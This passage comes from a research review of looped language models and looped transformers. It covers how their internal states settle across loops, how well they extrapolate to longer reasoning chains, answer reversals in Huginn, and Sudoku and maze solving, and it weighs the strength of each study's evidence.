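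These models therefore seem to refine their answers by repeating similar operations, each time from a better starting point. Ouro has no separate closing layers, so each loop ends with activations close to a token prediction. In later loops, its early layers first turn that prediction back into a more general representation. In Huginn, the accuracy of probes for the answers to science questions improved greatly over about the first ten loops and then levelled off.

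Once a state has settled, extra loops can't improve the answer, but they also do little harm. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that differed in how much of the old state each loop carried over directly. The version that carried over a quarter predicted text equally well when run for far more than the 16 loops it had trained with, while the version that carried over all of it got worse. Feeding the original input into every loop also made most untrained designs more stable.

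However, we cannot tell from settling whether a model works in steps, because a model could follow a chain for eight loops and settle only after reaching the end. Blayney and colleagues mostly measured the models on math problems followed by complete written solutions, so many tokens required little hidden reasoning. They say it is unclear whether a tendency to settle helps or limits reasoning.

A loop may also matter in training and do little afterwards. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that Parcae's predictions improve with each loop up to about eight. In the paper's own "attractor models", the layers before the loop are trained together with a loop that runs until its state stops changing (a fixed point). Those layers learned to produce a state so close to the fixed point that the model worked well with no loops at all. So if predictions don't improve from loop to loop, the earlier layers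 may have learned to produce nearly the same state the loop would reach.

### Longer chains with more loops

Extra loops are more useful when the problem has more steps. In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer blocks on chains of remembered facts, adding longer chains whenever a model had mastered the shorter ones. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. It could follow chains of up to 24 hops when it ran for more loops, but could not go far beyond 16 with only eight. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not extrapolate to longer chains.

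Models trained with more loops also extrapolated further from the same data. With training chains of up to 12 hops, a model trained with six loops reached 14 hops, and one trained with eight reached 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from running extra loops.

Most of the training went into learning the procedure. One model needed over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four hops but relatively few more to reach 19 hops. Xu and colleagues' star-graph experiments suggested the same.

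In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced activations at different positions, they found that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations in the question. Without this causal test, they might have mistaken a guess based on the end of the question for 80 hidden steps. The guess worked because many starting points in that set of facts led to the same place after enough steps, just as many countries share an answer when the question asks for the continent of their capital. To remove this shortcut, the researchers rebuilt the facts so that no relation led from two entities to the same one. The results of up to 24 hops come from the rebuilt version.

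Even the improved models eventually overthink, meaning that their confidence in the right answer peaks and then declines with further loops. Confidence declined more slowly in models trained with a varying number of loops, but the best of these gained nothing beyond about 15 loops. Feeding the question in again at every loop helped the maze networks but did not solve the problem here.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) retrained this kind of model and followed 340 new questions from loop to loop. The right answer typically first appeared after one loop for short chains and after four loops for chains of nine or ten hops. The model's confidence in the answer jumped sharply in a single loop, and the intermediate entities never became readable through its output layer.

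This single-author study used one set of invented facts and the same random seed as the original, so other training runs may behave differently. The missing intermediate entities are also weak evidence that the model skips steps, because Sesodia and colleagues used probes to find intermediate points in runs where the output layer did not show them. The finding that longer chains take more loops is more reliable, and Kohli and colleagues had also observed it.

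### Choosing between answers

The most direct claim of search inside a looped language model also concerns Huginn. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and read its top answer after each of 30 loops. One question asks what starfish are, given that they are not fish. Huginn first spread its probability over the four options, then gave the most to "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm".

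Cui and Ye counted a reversal when the model preferred one answer for at least three loops and later settled on another for at least three. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three wrong options. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. With the original wrong options, the model's preferences took 54% more loops to settle, on average, than when the researchers replaced those options with obviously unrelated ones. With no correct option available, the model remained uncertain.

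Cui and Ye call this search with backtracking. Huginn does choose between alternatives here, which the models that followed chains never had to do. But the question supplies all four options, so the model doesn't have to generate any, and none of them is a sequence of actions. A gradual build-up of evidence could also make the model change its answer. Word associations might favour "fish" in the first loops, while the knowledge that starfish are echinoderms takes longer to affect the answer. The model would then switch without rejecting its first answer or returning to an earlier point.

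The study also changed only the questions, not the model's activations. A causal test could strengthen "fish" in the activations after the switch, or remove it before the switch, and check how this affects the final choice. Cui and Ye report higher accuracy in cases with a reversal, but those questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected accuracy. Cui and Ye, two independent researchers, studied one model on questions they wrote themselves, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

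### Puzzles with real alternatives

None of these studies tested looped language models on Sokoban, mazes or any other task that requires building and comparing routes. The closest evidence comes from small looped transformers trained only on puzzles, such as HRM. As described earlier, Rodrigues and Kang could disrupt HRM's path through a maze by inserting the state from another maze.

Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku experiments provide evidence that the draft solution improves. HRM keeps most of this draft in its high-level state. Freezing that state near the start of the run lowered per-cell accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later lowered accuracy by less. Moving a later state into an earlier segment slightly improved the result, while moving an earlier state into a later segment made it worse. But they could not isolate the parts of the state that mattered. Removing the 50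 most active features found by a sparse autoencoder did about as much damage as removing 50 random ones.

Ren and Liu offer a possible explanation of how HRM gets stuck on wrong Sudoku answers. The states it settles in can be interpreted as local minima in the number of broken rules, where small changes would only add conflicts. A process that repeatedly reduces conflicts could get stuck in such states. But Ren and Liu chose this measure, and HRM may not compute any such score.

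Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) showed in *Equilibrium Reasoners* that a network can solve many more puzzles with extra loops if training prepares it for them. They started each training run from a random state and added a little noise at every step, so that the network learned to reach the solution from many different states. The Sudoku network in the table uses no attention, while the maze network is a looped transformer. Both were trained with up to 16 rounds of looping.

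| Test setting | Sudoku solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 rounds | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 rounds | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 rounds from each of 128 random starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Ordinary networks with up to 64 layers solved at most 2.6% of the Sudokus and none of the mazes. In the looped networks, a more settled state usually meant a better answer, so Huang and colleagues could run a puzzle from many starting states and pick the run that settled most. As with Ren and Liu's majority vote, this selection happens outside the network, so it isn't evidence that a single run compares alternatives.

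Another, simpler possible explanation for the maze results is that the looped transformer fills dead ends. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) used the same mazes, each of which has a single correct path. Its much simpler model fills dead ends, and it solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes during tuning.

A more informative test would use mazes with several complete routes of different lengths. Researchers could check whether two routes are present in the activations after an early loop, then strengthen the longer one and see whether the model follows it.
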